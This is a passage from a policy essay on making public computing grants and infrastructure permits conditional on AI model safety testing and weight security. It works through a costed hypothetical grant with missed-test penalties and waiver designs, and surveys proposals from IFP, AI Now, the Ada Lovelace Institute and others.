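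Suspending access to public computing has little effect on a developer with plenty of its own. The Brookings Institution's *Middle power AI agency* puts expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion in 2026. Companies that rich will accept conditions on using a public machine only if the burden is very small.

The state loses leverage over a developer with each hour of computing time it delivers, and has none left after the last, because a developer that has finished training can copy its weights and leave. Safety tests therefore have to fall due while a good part of the grant remains.

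### A worked agreement with a missed test

A hypothetical developer wins 8 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer for one calendar year. That is equivalent to running a little over 900 chips round the clock, about a sixth of the chips in Britain's Isambard-AI. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the grant is worth $24 million. The operator releases the hours in quarterly tranches of 2 million, enough for about 22,000 a day.

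The developer must give evaluators its model by 31 May. Cooperating with the test would cost it about $1 million in staff time. It misses the deadline, and the agreement sets out what follows:

- From 1 June the developer has 14 days to comply. The operator publishes the notice but does not cut its time.
- From 15 June it gets half its daily hours, and loses the rest for good.
- From 1 July it gets nothing, and the operator holds back the third tranche.
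- On 1 September the agreement ends. The remaining hours go to other users, and the developer must pay for those it has used if it has released the model untested.

By 1 July the developer stands to lose 4 million computing hours, worth $12 million, by avoiding a test that costs $1 million. If it provides the model on 10 July, it will have lost half its time for 16 days and all of it for ten. That is about 396,000 hours, worth $1.2 million, or roughly 5% of the grant. The state will have lost very little, because other researchers used those hours.

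The agreement might also include a clause that lets a minister waive any term "in the interest of national security". If the developer says that the armed forces want its model for cyber defence by August, the minister could sign a waiver on 10 June with no end date and keep the reasons secret. The developer would then receive all 8 million hours without the evaluators ever seeing the model, even if every other obligation had worked as intended.

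A narrower exception gives the armed forces what they asked for and keeps the test. The waiver lasts 60 days, until 9 August. The minister must tell the legislature within a week and disclose publicly that a waiver exists. Meanwhile, evaluators with security clearances test the model on a secure system. If the developer still refuses the evaluators access, the cuts begin on 10 August. By then the operator would have released 40 days of the computing time for the second half of the year and would still hold about 3.1 million hours, worth $9.4 million.

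| | No exception | Open-ended exception | 60-day exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 June | Half the machine time | All of it | All of it |
| 1 to 10 July | None | All of it | All of it |
| Test | Begins 10 July | Never happens | Happens by 9 August, or the cuts begin |
| What the public learns | That the developer missed a test | Possibly nothing | That a waiver exists and when it ends |
| Hours received in the year | 7.6 million | 8 million | 8 million if the test happens |

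The ordinary version would fail if the model could earn $1 million a day. Releasing it a month early would then bring in $30 million, more than the $12 million of machine time at risk, so a developer with enough chips of its own would skip the test.

A fine could make up the difference, but it has to be large. Warner's bill would set a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, which is only $3 million a month. King & Spalding note that the Attorney General would first have to give the company notice and seven days to comply. A developer could apparently release its model, hand it to the NSA within seven days of the notice and pay nothing, even though the duty was meant to get the model tested before release.

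### Published proposals

The best-developed proposals offer faster permits in exchange for stronger security. IFP wants the government to designate "special compute zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, help finance their power plants and speed up approvals. In return, the companies would protect their models against foreign states. IFP argues that AI companies are racing one another, so a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't do the same. Applying the condition to every company that wants fast power would remove that disadvantage. IFP would also have the Energy Department release its loans in stages as projects reach benchmarks, and it cites the smart-grid grants of 2009, whose recipients all had to adopt cybersecurity plans.

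Others have proposed similar exchanges. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, pairs quicker power permits with federal minimum standards for the physical and digital security of data centres. It recommends spending at least $2 billion extra on security by 2030 alongside at least $500 billion on computing, so security would add about 0.4% to the cost. Ben Buchanan, who helped to design Biden's AI strategy, and Collins call for a broader deal between technology companies and the government in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025).

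Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast lanes for projects that meet published criteria, such as paying for new power plants or accepting cuts in supply when the grid is under strain. They advise governments not to spend public money on such a profitable industry. Their suggested criteria do not include model testing, but they expect countries that host AI computing to have a say in which safety evaluations developers must carry out.

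The AI Now Institute takes the opposite political position. It would prefer subsidies for AI companies to be repealed, and says the conditions it proposes should never be used to justify new subsidies. Companies that did receive support would have to pay the full cost of their electricity, use renewable power, hire locally, forgo share buybacks and report every month. On federal land, its companion proposal *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* would allow only publicly owned data centres that do no defence research.

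The institute's conditions do not cover testing or guarding models, and IFP's deal mainly with theft. A company could meet both sets of conditions and still release a dangerous model that nobody outside the company had examined.

In their paper for CNAS, Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease recommend attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure, but do not specify the conditions. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, suggest that users of public computing could be required to run safety tests that regulators and standards bodies would help design. They also suggest that users publish their findings and share the models they train. Letting anyone download a model conflicts with protecting its weights from theft. A funder could resolve this by requiring users to share weaker models and protect the weights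 of models above a set level of capability.

Technology may eventually make some of these conditions easier to enforce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explores hardware features that would let governments make access to large-scale computing depend on agreed rules, and warns that some users would have a strong incentive to evade them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, describes the aim of verification as checking claims about training, testing and computing without exposing a developer's secrets.

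### Calling safety a security matter

Security conditions have outlasted social ones in several American programmes, so supporters of safety obligations have a tactical reason to present them as security measures. They can also reasonably argue that safety is part of national security. Gertz and Kilcrease list three national security interests in AI: limiting misuse, keeping systems reliable and under control, and staying ahead of rivals. On that view, a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, or pursues goals its developers did not intend, threatens the nation as directly as a stolen model does.

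Trump's June 2026 order supports the tactical argument. Less than a year after revoking Biden's testing term, he reintroduced government access to unreleased models in an order about cybersecurity. It is hard to imagine him doing this to protect consumers.

But the new version is much less demanding. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any requirement for a licence or prior approval. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set 90 days of access rather than 30, and that Trump postponed the signing amid worries about overregulation. The tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model would not count as covered merely because it gave dangerous medical advice or helped somebody make a poison. The government will keep the benchmarks classified.

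Security powers tend to separate friends from enemies, but that distinction does not always match the danger to the public. Brookings reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive made Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive may have helped keep those models from rival states, but it did not reduce the harm an American criminal could do with them.

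Secrecy is another drawback. IFP suggests using the rules on classified information to keep parts of environmental reviews from the public, and says this would limit opponents' ability to challenge projects in court. Officials could keep safety tests secret in the same way. *AI First* (2026), a report by the Climate and Community Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that talk of a race has already made AI seem "too strategic to fail" while the government dismantles environmental protections.

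Legislators can answer part of this objection through drafting. Warner's bill covers models that pose serious risks to national security, to national economic security or to "public health or safety", so a future official could not easily confine it to foreign threats. Giving the tests to the NSA weakens the bill in this respect, because the agency works mostly in secret and has little reason to study harms that no adversary causes. A funder could instead have cleared evaluators examine cyber and weapons risks, and have a civilian institute examine the rest and publish a summary of what it tested and whether the developer fixed the problems.

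Gertz and Kilcrease point out that the interest in staying ahead may lead governments to neglect the other two interests, and the wording of a statute cannot remove that conflict. A minister who accepts a test because of a threat can later cite the same threat to waive it. The security argument is therefore a good way to win votes for testing and for protecting weights, provided that the statute also gives a reason for them that does not depend on the race to stay ahead.

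### Whether developers would go elsewhere

Industry's most practical objection is that companies will respond to conditions by building with private money or in another country. That risk seems to depend on the kind of condition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that large projects typically take about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second of the ten countries in their model, but one extra year of delay would drop it to fifth, so a condition that delays opening could well drive a project abroad.

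A safety obligation that costs only money probably would not deter companies from accepting support. At $550 million a year, two weeks of delay cost about $21 million, so a company offered a permit two weeks sooner would still gain if the accompanying security and testing programme cost $20 million, about 0.2% of the value of the data centre. Evaluators can do most of their work while the developer prepares a model for release, and the model's weights need protecting in any case.

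Companies have already accepted expensive terms in exchange for speed. *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026), from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, reports that the largest technology companies have committed to fund grid upgrades and new power sources while Washington offers faster permits and federal land. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Army is offering land at nine bases to developers who can keep the base supplied for 14 days if the public grid fails. Neither example involves a safety obligation, and a developer may object more to showing the government its model than to paying for a power line.

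Only a general law can bind companies that need no public help. Safety conditions on computing support are useful mainly until such a law exists, or where it leaves gaps.

Small developers and universities need public machines but cannot handle much paperwork, as the small firms that abandoned Europe's joint subsidy projects found. Davies and Vipra warn that strict conditions could deter valuable research. Users of Isambard-AI already accept the standard terms of Britain's public research funder, which, according to Isambard's *Schedule 1*, allow the funder to publish information about each award. A funder could leave most users on similar terms and add the safety obligations only above a threshold, such as 1 million chip-hours a year. The operator's records would show who had crossed it, and a university team training a modest model would not have to hire someone to fill in the forms.
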